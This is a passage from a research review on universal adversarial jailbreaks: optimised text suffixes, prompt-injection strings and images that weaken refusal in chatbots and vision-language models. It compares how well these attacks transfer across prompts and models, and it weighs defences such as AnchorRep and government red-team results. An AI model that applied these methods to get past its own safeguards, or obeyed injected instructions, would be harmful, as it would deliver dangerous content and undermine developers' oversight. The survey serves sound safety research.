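Both explanations concern the last few tokens before the answer, but they describe different steps. Dominance measures where the information at those tokens comes from, and push measures how the model's tendency to refuse has changed. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that dominance produces push, because the harmful instruction activates the refusal direction and a suffix that crowds out the instruction therefore lowers the activation along it.

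A simple example shows that this is only one possibility. Suppose the instruction contributes 4 units along the refusal direction. A suffix that takes half of the instruction's attention reduces this to 2, a push of 2. Another suffix might leave the instruction's contribution at 4 and add −2 of its own, for the same push. Conversely, a long passage of harmless text could attract much of the attention without changing refusal much. Dominance and push should therefore often rise together, but neither guarantees the other.

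Ben-Tov and colleagues recomputed dominance along a fixed direction, the difference between the average activations of successful and failed GCG attacks, and found much the same relationship with universality. This direction separates successful attacks from failed ones, whereas the refusal direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open whether the two directions coincide.

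The explanations are therefore compatible, but neither group measured both dominance and push on the same suffixes, and the only models both groups used were two sizes of Qwen2.5. A direct test would measure both quantities for one set of suffixes and check whether dominance still predicts universality among suffixes with equal push. If it does not, dominance probably acts through push.

An earlier result limits how far this explanation extends to classifiers but does not count against it for chatbots. Subhash and colleagues expected a trigger to draw a disproportionate share of attention in DistilBERT, a small classifier of film reviews, but found no conclusive sign of it. Unlike a chatbot, that model has no refusal to overcome and no template tokens before an answer. They also examined only the attention weights, while dominance also takes into account the vectors that those weights multiply.

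### Fitting one prompt and working on many

When a suffix is computed for a single prompt, a lower loss means a better fit to that prompt. It may not mean more success on other prompts, because the suffix can overfit, meaning that it depends on peculiarities of the prompt used to find it. In an appendix to *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) report that suffixes with a poor fit did better on other prompts.

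Wertheizer and colleagues tested 15 suffixes on the open model Mistral-7B, with 29 harmful prompts that none of the suffixes had been computed for. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent. Suffixes with a loss of at least 1.5 on the prompt they were computed for succeeded 71.3 per cent of the time, and the others 46.3 per cent. The researchers suggest that a long search fits the suffix to the wording of its own prompt, while a less complete search keeps it closer to a general weakness.

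The comparison is weaker than the percentages make it look. The three averages are consistent only if the first group had three suffixes and the second had twelve. One of the three succeeded on 93.1 per cent of the prompts, so the other two averaged about 60 per cent. The suffixes also came from searches on five different models, so a high loss may only mean that the source model was hard to attack. In that case, the difference would reflect the source model rather than overfitting.

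A second experiment in the same appendix avoids both problems and shows the opposite trend. The researchers computed suffixes on Mistral-7B itself for ten prompts, stopped the search at six different points, and tried the results on eight other prompts. As the average loss fell from 2.94 to 1.06, success on the other prompts rose from 30.0 to 36.2 per cent. This difference of about five attacks in 80 is not firm evidence that further fitting helps, but it is some evidence against the idea that further fitting does harm. Suffixes from early in the search already achieved most of the success on other prompts, and further fitting added little.

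*AnchorRep* states in its main text that success varied little with the loss, which matches the second experiment better than the first. The safest reading is that how well a suffix fits one prompt is only loosely related to how well it works on many. Ball and colleagues similarly found that a suffix can fail on the question it was optimized for and work on others.

The appendix also supports their result on meaning. Wertheizer and colleagues sorted suffixes and prompts by type of harm and found that suffixes did not work best on prompts of their own type. Suffixes computed for cybercrime requests succeeded on 48 per cent of other cybercrime prompts and 79 per cent of prompts in a general category of illegal acts.

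All of this comes from one preprint and essentially from one model. Suffixes worked on fewer than 1 per cent of other prompts on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and on 5.3 per cent on Qwen-1.5-14B. Wertheizer and colleagues infer that universal suffixes are a sign of weak safety training. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Ball and colleagues saw suffixes carry over between prompts on Llama-2, which they count among the models harder to attack. The rates also depend on how answers are judged. The automatic procedure used for Mistral missed 28 per cent of the harmful answers in a labelled set of 500.

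### A defence that alters the representation of harmful prompts

*AnchorRep* mainly describes a defence. The defender picks a second model, the anchor, and trains a small set of added weights so that the defended model represents harmful prompts differently from the anchor. The similarity measure compares how a set of prompts relate to one another inside each model, so the two models' vectors can differ in length. Further loss terms encourage refusal of harmful prompts and preserve answers to ordinary ones. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial suffixes.

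On Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate on other prompts from 51.3 to 1.8 per cent. The reduction was similar for all types of harm and for suffixes with high and low losses. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the defence removes a weakness that all the suffixes share. Its training included no suffixes, so it cannot have learned to recognise particular strings.

The defender's loss is also a weighted sum of competing goals, and tests with different weights suggest that the terms encouraging refusal are enough to block the suffixes. When the researchers removed the similarity term, none of the suffixes computed on 19 other models and on Mistral itself succeeded. But the model then refused 32.4 percentage points more of a set of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 4.1 points more under the chosen weights. At the right weight, the similarity term seems to keep the model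 from refusing too much. At too high a weight, it also damaged ordinary answers.

The 1.8 per cent figure also applies only to suffixes computed without access to the defended model. When Wertheizer and colleagues ran GCG directly on the defended Mistral, with a new suffix for each of 100 prompts, 40 per cent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 76 per cent before the defence. An attack that rewords the request instead of adding a suffix succeeded on 58 per cent of prompts before and after the defence.

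## Whether text suffixes carry over to other language models

An attacker who has to use a surrogate model needs suffixes that carry over to another model as well as to new prompts. Zou et al. (2023) reported that suffixes computed on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the same attack on a wider range of open models and found that transfer was inconsistent and often absent. Differences in measurement explain much, but not all, of the gap between the two results.

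### Suffixes from small open models on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues extended their objective from several prompts to several models by adding a loss for each pair of prompt and model. They computed two suffixes on 25 harmful requests and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot. For a third suffix, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chatbot, for a total of 100 objectives. The search limits the length of each gradient before adding it to the others, so no objective can dominate the step just because its gradient is large.

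They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to commercial chatbots, so a suffix had to carry over to new prompts and a new model at once. Their highest figures count a request as a success if at least one of four suffixes worked on it. (The fourth was a longer string made from the other three.) By that count, the attack succeeded on 86.6 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0 per cent to Google's PaLM-2, 47.9 per cent to Anthropic's Claude 1 and 46.9 per cent to GPT-4. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied with 8.0 per cent of the requests, GPT-3.5 with 1.8 per cent and the others with none. Claude 2 resisted almost completely, at 2.1 per cent. (The paper's text gives 87.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 for GPT-4, both higher than its table.)

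Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the request, which they say may take human judgement to decide. Meade and colleagues describe the test in practice as string matching, where a response counts as a success if it contains no typical refusal phrase from a list, such as "I cannot". PaLM-2's answers varied from run to run, so Zou and colleagues collected eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied, which gave PaLM-2 more chances to fail than the other models.

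"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's answers, which would make Vicuna a good surrogate for them. This cannot be the full explanation, since no such link explains the results for PaLM-2. But the choice of surrogate clearly mattered. The better of the two suffixes computed on Vicuna alone succeeded on 2.6 per cent of requests to Claude 1, while the suffix computed on both Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 37.6 per cent.

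The suffixes also showed signs of overfitting to the surrogates. Success on models not used in the search rose during the first half of the run and then declined, although the loss on the surrogates did not get worse.

### A test on thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues took the three sets of source models that Zou's team had used and computed three suffixes on each. They tried these on open models from eight families, 13 models in all, and had another model, Llama-Guard, judge whether each answer was harmful. For every suffix they reported the change in success rate over no suffix:

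$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}}\big)$$

The subtraction matters for models that already answer many harmful requests. Koala-7B gave harmful answers to 32 per cent of the unaltered test requests, so a suffix with a raw success rate of 40 per cent would have added only eight percentage points.

Suffixes from two of the three sets of source models worked to some extent on MPT-7B, and those computed only on Vicuna worked on Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the average change was zero. Since the measure cannot be negative, none of the suffixes made these models answer more harmfully. These zeros are more striking because the test requests were the same 25 that Meade and colleagues had used to compute the suffixes, so the suffixes had to carry over only to a new model, not to new prompts.

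They next computed suffixes on the resistant models themselves, to see whether attacking a harder target would produce a more general attack. None of these suffixes worked on either size of Llama2-Chat unless the search had included a Llama2-Chat model. Suffixes did not carry over reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions, which differ mainly in size.

The suffixes' failure to transfer between the two Llama2 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them hardly worked on their source model and so had little effect to carry over. On Llama2-13B, suffixes computed on that model produced an average change of 4 points, or one request in 25. Two of the three suffixes elicited nothing, so the third must have worked on about three requests. Measuring transfer separately would require selecting suffixes that succeed on their source model and then testing them on other models.

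### How much of the disagreement is measurement

Meade and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones, several of which they reproduced. They obtained similar success rates on the open models they rechecked, using the original string test and 388 new requests. They also confirmed transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They draw few conclusions from commercial systems because OpenAI may have changed either model since the earlier experiments.

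The largest difference in measurement is whether success is counted for the best suffix on each request or averaged over all suffixes. Suppose three suffixes each work on a different third of the requests. Every request then succeeds with one of the suffixes, but the average success rate is 33 per cent. Zou and colleagues' table allows an approximate conversion to the later measure, the average. It lists success rates for the better of the two Vicuna suffixes and for the suffix computed on Vicuna and Guanaco together. Counting the better Vicuna suffix twice therefore gives an upper limit on the average over all three. The last column below subtracts the success rate without a suffix from that limit.

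| Model | At least one of four suffixes works | Best of the three short suffixes | Average gain from the three short suffixes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.6% | 47.4% | 36.9 points |
| PaLM-2 | 66.0% | 36.1% | 33.2 points |
| GPT-4 | 46.9% | 34.5% | 24.7 points |
| Claude 1 | 47.9% | 37.6% | 14.3 points |
| Claude 2 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.6 points |

The conversion more than halves the figure for GPT-3.5 and cuts Claude 1's by at least 70 per cent. An attacker with several suffixes can try them all, so the first column measures the risk to a system that allows repeated attempts. The last column better indicates whether a single run of the search produces a transferable suffix.

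String matching can also overstate success rates, because an answer may avoid every refusal phrase without being harmful. Meade and colleagues show a reply that agrees to a request about shoplifting but then gives advice on preventing theft. A string test would normally count that as a success, while a judge of harmfulness should not. String matching can also miss successes, since the list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", a word that a harmful answer might well contain. Llama-Guard is limited too, because it labels harm rather than usefulness, and in these tests it was given only the first 64 tokens of an answer.

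The choice of requests also affects the measured success rate. Zou's team took theirs from AdvBench, which they had built and in which 25 instructions contain the word "bomb". When many requests are near-duplicates, a suffix that works on one will probably work on the others, so the success rate depends heavily on a few topics. Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset.

Even after all these adjustments, the two groups disagree about Llama-2-Chat. Zou and colleagues list it among the models their attack worked on, but Meade and colleagues found no effect on its 7B version. The groups also got different results when they attacked that model directly. Zou's team reported a single suffix that worked on 84 per cent of new requests. Three attempts to reproduce this, scored with the same string test, gave substantially different results that varied widely between suffixes. One successful run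 shows that a strong suffix exists, but not that the search usually finds one. Meade and colleagues make the same distinction and do not claim that transferable suffixes don't exist.

They define consistent transfer as success on a majority of other models, so the result depends on which models are tested. The suffix computed on Vicuna and Guanaco worked on at least 29 per cent of requests for four of the five commercial models, so by that standard it transferred consistently in 2023. The test is harder to pass when nearly half the models come from the three families that resisted best.

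### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning

The Llama2-Chat, Gemma and Starling families all received safety training through preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between answers and becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. The usual methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other models had at most learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of good answers.

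Fine-tuned and preference-optimised models can look equally safe until someone attacks them. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama2-7B, which has no safety training, on answers written by Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting imitation gave harmful answers to 0.2 per cent of requests, averaged over five collections, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave none. Yet the search for a suffix succeeded within its first few steps on the imitation and three other fine-tuned models, and suffixes computed on these models were more successful than those computed on the preference-optimised ones. A suffix that worked on the requests used to compute it also worked on new ones, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not covered.

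Success was lower on Q-Harm, one of the five collections, perhaps partly because it includes harmless questions, such as which country the Dutch live in. Such questions are unlikely to draw a harmful answer with any suffix.

The difference in robustness may arise because fine-tuning only raises the probability of the refusals in its examples, while preference optimisation can also lower the probability of a harmful answer. A suffix that disrupts the refusal would then still have to overcome the lower probability of the harmful answer. Meade and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and the models they compared differ in training data as well as method. The imitation model learned from ordinary conversations, another fine-tuned model saw 2,000 safety examples, and the developers of Llama2-Chat may have used far more safety data than either. A cleaner experiment would apply each method to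 a copy of the same base model, using the same harmful requests.

A model's system prompt may also affect whether it resists transferred suffixes. Meade and colleagues gave Llama2-Chat, Starling and OpenChat-3.5 the same long system prompt telling them to avoid harmful content. OpenChat-3.5 is the one fine-tuned model they single out for resisting transferred suffixes. But the prompt cannot explain the whole pattern, because Gemma resisted the suffixes without such a prompt, and the model trained to imitate Llama2-Chat was still vulnerable to them even though its training had included the prompt.

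GPT-3.5 is an exception to the rule. OpenAI trained it with human preferences, yet both groups found that suffixes transferred to it. Preference optimisation also does not rule out a direct attack. The strongest of Ben-Tov and colleagues' many suffixes worked widely on Gemma2-2B, a later model from one of the resistant families. Meade and colleagues had only three suffixes for each source, so they could easily have missed the rare strong ones.

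### Strong and weak models, and models of one family

Transfer can be much better in one direction than in the other. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B than Qwen's did on Llama, the more strongly aligned of the two. They also tested whether the three features that predict success on a single model predict transfer. For suffixes taken from Llama to Qwen, each standard deviation increase in the push away from the refusal direction multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. The three features together explained 35 per cent of the variance, about half as much as for suffixes computed on Qwen itself. From Qwen to Llama, no feature had a significant effect, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

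The asymmetry may be due more to the targets than to the sources, so it does not establish that an attacker should prefer a well-defended surrogate. Of Ball and colleagues' four models, Qwen was the easiest to attack with its own suffixes and Llama-3.2 the hardest. With only one pair of models, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Its result is compatible with Meade and colleagues' finding that a strongly aligned source gave no benefit when the target was also strongly aligned.

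A model that is easy to attack can also make transfer between model families look stronger than it is. *AnchorRep* had already found Mistral-7B unusually vulnerable to suffixes from other models. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports that at least one of six suffixes from other families worked on 92.7 per cent of requests to Mistral-7B, but simply asking the model to begin with an agreeing phrase worked on 51.7 per cent.

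The most informative recent test, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026), includes commercial models from 2025 and starts only with strings that worked on their source model. It studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something like send a message its user never asked for. The search optimises tokens on both sides of the instruction. The test software checks whether the agent has actually done what the attacker wanted, so measuring success doesn't require a judge or a list of phrases.

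Hofer and colleagues computed the strings on Qwen3-4B and then tried them on seven other models without further optimisation. They computed some strings from a single task and others from 18 tasks at once.

| Target | Success, strings computed on one task | Success, strings computed on many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
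| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The strings transferred substantially to other Qwen models, even one with nearly 60 times as many parameters, but barely to models outside the family. Strings computed on many tasks had a lower success rate on the model they were computed on than strings computed on one task, but they kept more of it on other models. On Qwen3-32B they kept 76 per cent of their original success rate, compared with 40 per cent for the single-task strings. Making a string work on more inputs therefore seems to have helped it work on related models too, perhaps because it relied less on the details of any one task.

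The figures within the family probably overstate the contribution of the optimised tokens. Without such tokens, Qwen3-4B still obeyed a plainly worded instruction in about 25 per cent of tasks in one of the four test environments and 20 per cent in another. If the larger Qwen models do the same, part of the attack's success rate on them is not due to transfer. Subtracting the success rate of the plain instruction, as Meade and colleagues did for suffixes, would show how much the tokens add. The results also may not apply directly to suffixes for harmful requests, because they concern prompt injection, in which the instruction may be harmless and the attack need not overcome a trained refusal.

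GPT-5 was still vulnerable to prompt injection, even though the suffixes did not transfer to it. When Hofer and colleagues had another language model write injections in ordinary prose and revise them using GPT-5's responses, the average success rate was at most 4.7 per cent. But on 30 per cent of tasks, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded. As in the 2023 experiments, the figure is far higher when a task counts as a success if any attempt works.

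### Tests of deployed systems in 2025 and 2026

Government testers use "universal jailbreak" in another sense. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines it as a way past a system's safeguards that works consistently enough to support a harmful project with many requests. Such a jailbreak has to work across requests, but it need not work on a second system or be a suffix. A test for universal jailbreaks therefore measures how well one deployed system holds up against determined experts, not whether a string computed on an open model would work on that system.

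The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, found that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's summary. However, Computer Weekly reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

The published summary of Davies's talk says that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. It also describes models with openly available weights as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on tests of general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The summary attributes the improvement to engineering effort on safeguards, and a more capable model is not automatically harder to break.

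The risk from outside attackers is hard to estimate from these times. When the institute tested biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the company's internal safety monitors. An outside attacker would have none of these and might need much longer, but outsiders are more numerous and have no deadline.

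Results from 2026 continue both trends. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, reports that Davies's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained advice on hacking. The institute passes such findings to the companies so they can fix the weaknesses.

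In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed these tests itself and also describes finding and fixing jailbreaks before release, so a fixed set of known attacks may make the newer model look more robust than it is.

The gain did not fully carry over to the next release. OpenAI changed the successor models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to its safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In his reading, the change only partly made up for the loss.

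## Images that work on many prompts but rarely on other models

Many chatbots accept images as well as text, so an attacker can also put a universal trigger in a picture. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested such attacks on more than 40 open models. The images always worked on the models they were made to attack, even with prompts not used in the search, but almost never on any other model. The gap between transfer to new prompts and transfer to new models is wider for these images than for text suffixes, some of which also work on other models.

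### How an image acts as a trigger

A vision-language model (VLM) usually has three parts. A vision encoder, such as CLIP, turns the image into a list of vectors. A small network called the connector converts these into vectors like the ones the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes these vectors together with the prompt and writes an answer. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) call models with this design adapter-based and distinguish them from early-fusion models, in which one tokeniser handles text and images in a shared space from the start.

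The language model processes an image as extra input, so one image can weaken refusal across many different requests, just as an adversarial suffix can. An image is also easier to optimise than a suffix because pixel values, unlike tokens, can change gradually.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for one image $v$ that makes $K$ models give compliant answers to $N$ harmful prompts:

$$\min_v\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log p_k\big(y_n \mid x_n, v\big)$$

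Here $x_n$ is a prompt, $y_n$ is the answer the attacker wants, and $p_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to that answer. This is again a sum with equal weights. With 416 AdvBench search prompts and eight models, the sum combines 3,328 objectives. Each pixel could take any value, so the trigger was a whole image rather than a faint change to a photograph.

The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each answer from 1 to 5 for how harmful it was and how much it would help someone with bad intentions. They rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100 per cent, so their percentages are average ratings, not success rates. A score of 87.5 per cent corresponds to an average rating of 4.5 on the original scale.

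### Thirty models, one at a time

The researchers first attacked 30 models separately. They took most of their models from Prismatic, a suite of VLMs that combine different vision encoders, language models and training data, and built 18 more with the same code. Every attack succeeded in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training before it was connected to the vision encoder.

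None of the images had a clear effect on any other model. This held whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, whether the search started from noise or a photograph, and whichever of three prompt collections the researchers used.

The images failed even on models with weak defences, so strong safeguards cannot explain the failure. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the open VLMs they surveyed had no safety training of their own, and attaching a vision encoder tends to undo some of the language model's existing safety training.

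### Eight models at once

Computing a perturbation on several image classifiers usually helps it fool others, so the researchers tried the same with VLMs, computing one image for each of three sets of eight models. Each image again worked on new prompts for all eight models in its set, but it didn't work on any model outside the set. Running the search for much longer didn't help.

The attack on eight models took about as many steps as an attack on one and reached the same loss. An equally weighted sum met every objective. Min-max weighting and MGDA would have had almost nothing to correct, because no model lagged behind the others. In Bui and colleagues' attack on four image classifiers, fooling all four at once was the hard part, and better weights helped a lot. The attack on eight models could set every pixel freely, which probably explains much of the difference, since Bui and colleagues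 allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8 out of 255.

The image met all the objectives but had overfitted to the eight models and almost never worked on others. An attacker who sees an image work on eight different VLMs therefore has little reason to expect it to work on a ninth. Competition between objectives also cannot be the general reason universal triggers fail to transfer, because this image failed to transfer without any such competition.

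Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out the existence of transferable images. They had too little computing power to try more elaborate attacks, and they say that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings.

### Models with a common origin

The researchers then tested transfer between models that started out identical, where it should be easiest. Four VLMs had the same vision encoder, language model and random starting values for the connector. The first trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus more data. An image computed for the first model raised the average rating on the others from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with about 87.5 per cent on the first model.

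Images also transferred between nearby checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. An image computed for a model after one pass through its training data still partly worked on that model after 1.25 or 1.5 passes. After three passes, the rating was about 40 per cent, not far above the 30 per cent the model scored without an attack.

A small change in training prevented transfer altogether. Some developers of VLMs train the connector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. An image computed for a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model that started from the same components but was trained in two. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage effectively gives the connector a different starting point. They take this as a strong sign that how a model passes visual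 information to its language model matters for transfer.

Their last experiment used nine of these closely related models. They held out one as the target and computed an image on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as they used more models, and with all eight the ratings on most targets came close to the maximum. The exception was the model whose connector was first trained alone. Even the image computed on all eight others did not work on it.

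Eight surrogate models gave nearly perfect transfer in this experiment and none in the earlier one. Using more surrogates helps only if they resemble the target, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar". An outside attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model. The finding matters more for open models, since many developers fine-tune the same public model and publish their versions.

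### Too many possible images?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images rarely transfer because there are too many possible images to search over. By their rough count, there are at most $10^{100}$ possible text suffixes of the usual length, but about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$ possible images of the size they used. A great many images will work on any given model. Requiring an image to work on eight models rules out most of these but still leaves a vast number, and the search does not favor those that would also work on a ninth. This would explain why attacking eight models was as quick as attacking one. If this is right, adding more surrogates will not improve transfer much, and the attacker needs to restrict the image itself.

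But the count alone cannot explain the failure to transfer. The universal perturbations of 2016 could take about $10^{199{,}000}$ forms, even with their tight limit on pixel changes, yet they often fooled other classifiers. Their goal was easier because any wrong label counted, so a larger share of the possible patterns would have worked. Transfer depends on how many of the patterns that work on one model also work on another, which a count of all possible patterns does not measure.

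### Models that represent images differently

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) later proposed a different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal representations. They expect input attacks to transfer to other models, but representation attacks to transfer only if the two models represent things in similar ways.

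Their argument starts with two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big)$$

The function $\phi$ turns an input into an internal vector, $w$ turns that vector into an output, and $Q$ is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The two outputs are equal for every input, so an altered input harms both networks equally. But if the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ to each network's internal vector, the first output changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

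Suppose $w$ and $\delta$ are both $(1, 0)$, so the first output changes by 1. If $Q$ turns vectors by 90 degrees, $Q\delta$ is $(0, 1)$ and the second output does not change. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the change in the second output is on average about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of the change in the first, and it has the wrong sign half the time. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, this ratio is about 1.2 per cent.

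Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like an internal change, because the connector inserts the image's vectors directly among the language model's own. The proof does not establish this, because pixels are an input just as words are. By the same proof, two VLMs that computed the same function would fail on the same images. Evidence for treating images differently therefore has to come from experiments.

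In one of these, Gupta and colleagues passed 100 ordinary images through pairs of VLMs and compared the vectors that came out of the connectors. No pair had similar vectors there, but VLMs with the same language model represented the images similarly again in its last layer. The researchers then skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the connector's output directly against the language model. These attacks did transfer, which supports the idea that transfer fails at the connector. This is a diagnostic test and not a practical attack, because someone who can only upload images cannot insert vectors after the connector.

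They also showed that text attacks could transfer between models when image attacks had not. Suffixes computed on two Prismatic models at a time were tested on 14 other models in the suite, where they worked on anywhere from none to all of the requests. There was some sign that they worked better on models that shared a language model with the source. The vision encoder made little or no difference, as expected, since the prompts had no image.

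Soft prompts provide further evidence. These are lists of vectors that an attacker places in front of the prompt without choosing actual words. Soft prompts computed on one language model mostly had no effect on independently developed models. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning, which agrees with the earlier finding that images transfer between checkpoints. Internal vectors from any two of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

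A second measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), was less informative. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for independent models. Unlike the cosine, CKA does not change when one model's vectors are rotated relative to the other's, so it cannot detect the kind of difference that blocks transfer in the proof.

Mismatched connectors seem to be only part of the explanation, for two reasons. First, two VLMs can represent a photograph of a cat with unrelated vectors and still both identify it as a cat, because each language model has learned to use its own connector's output. A mismatch should therefore stop only patterns whose effect depends on the exact vectors. Second, early-fusion models have no separate connector, yet Gupta and colleagues report that Rando and colleagues found no transfer between them either. Gupta and colleagues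 suppose that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test any early-fusion models.

### Fragile solutions

To find out why such images rarely work on other models, Lin and colleagues computed adversarial images for LLaVA-1.5 and measured how easily changes to the image or the model broke the attack. In the example they plot, changing the pixels by 0.03 in the most damaging direction stopped the attack, as did changing the model's parameters by only 0.0002. The search had apparently settled in a narrow valley of the loss, which almost any change leads out of.

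The fragility was greatest in the model's early layers. Mixing in 30 per cent of an ordinary image's features at layer 11 made the attack fail, but it still worked with 40 per cent mixed in at layer 31. The attack also came to rely on finer detail as the search went on. After 150 to 250 steps, it depended mostly on coarse patterns, but after 750 steps, removing a single band of fine detail could make it fail. Zou and colleagues saw a similar decline with text suffixes, which worked less well on other models after a long search.

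This account fits the gradual loss of transfer between checkpoints, because a later checkpoint is the same model with slightly different parameters. It explains less about transfer between two models that never shared parameters, since a wide valley in one model's loss need not overlap with a valley in the other's.

Lin and colleagues' remedy favours images that still work after small changes and rely less on fine detail. On three adapter-based models, it raised success rates by 0.5 to 11 points over a standard attack. The standard attack's own rates were already between 26 and 84 per cent, which looks very different from the 2024 results. But the average numbers of queries suggest that each request had about 100 attempts and counted as a success if any of them worked. Some of the targets also comply without any attack, and in a separate test LLaVA-1.6 answered 21 per cent of AdvBench requests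 this way. The modest gain over the standard attack is therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

### UltraBreak and the effect of restrictions

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) ran that separate test in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Their method, UltraBreak, computes one image on one surrogate model. They claim the image is universal, meaning it works on many harmful requests, and transferable, meaning it works on other models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the same two properties with the same goal, so the results can be compared. UltraBreak restricts the image to patterns that survive small geometric changes, and it rewards answers with the right meaning instead of exact wording.

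Transfer results need a baseline without the image. Niu and colleagues had earlier reported images that worked on several other VLMs, using string matching to judge success. Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published example prompts to the same target model without any image, and the model gave almost the same answer as it had with the image.

Cui and colleagues do report baselines, which are essential because their attack adds both an image and a fixed instruction about how the answer should begin to each request. The table gives success rates on AdvBench with no attack, with the instruction alone, and with the instruction plus one of two images. The first image came from a search without UltraBreak's restrictions.

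| Model | No attack | Instruction alone | With unrestricted image | With UltraBreak image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the instruction accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the image added less than two points. On the other three targets, the image added between 28 and 62 points to what the instruction achieved alone, so it did transfer to them. Two of these three models belong to the surrogate's family, but GLM-4.1V does not. Kimi-VL, which is missing from this comparison, rose from 4.4 per cent with no attack to 30.4 per cent with the full method.

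The results in the fourth column largely repeat the 2024 failure to transfer. Without the restrictions, the image worked well on the surrogate but raised the success rate on other models by at most 17 percentage points, and lowered it on LLaVA-1.6. An older method that optimises an image and a text suffix together did even worse, succeeding on 70 per cent of requests to the surrogate but 5.2 per cent on other models, slightly below the 6.0 per cent with no attack.

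UltraBreak therefore contradicts the broadest reading of the 2024 study, that images cannot transfer between unrelated VLMs, but it supports the study's conjecture about why they usually fail. Schaeffer and colleagues had predicted that transfer would need restrictions on the image more than additional surrogates, and UltraBreak used restrictions with a single surrogate. Nobody has yet run it on the Prismatic models, so some of its success may come from the choice of targets.

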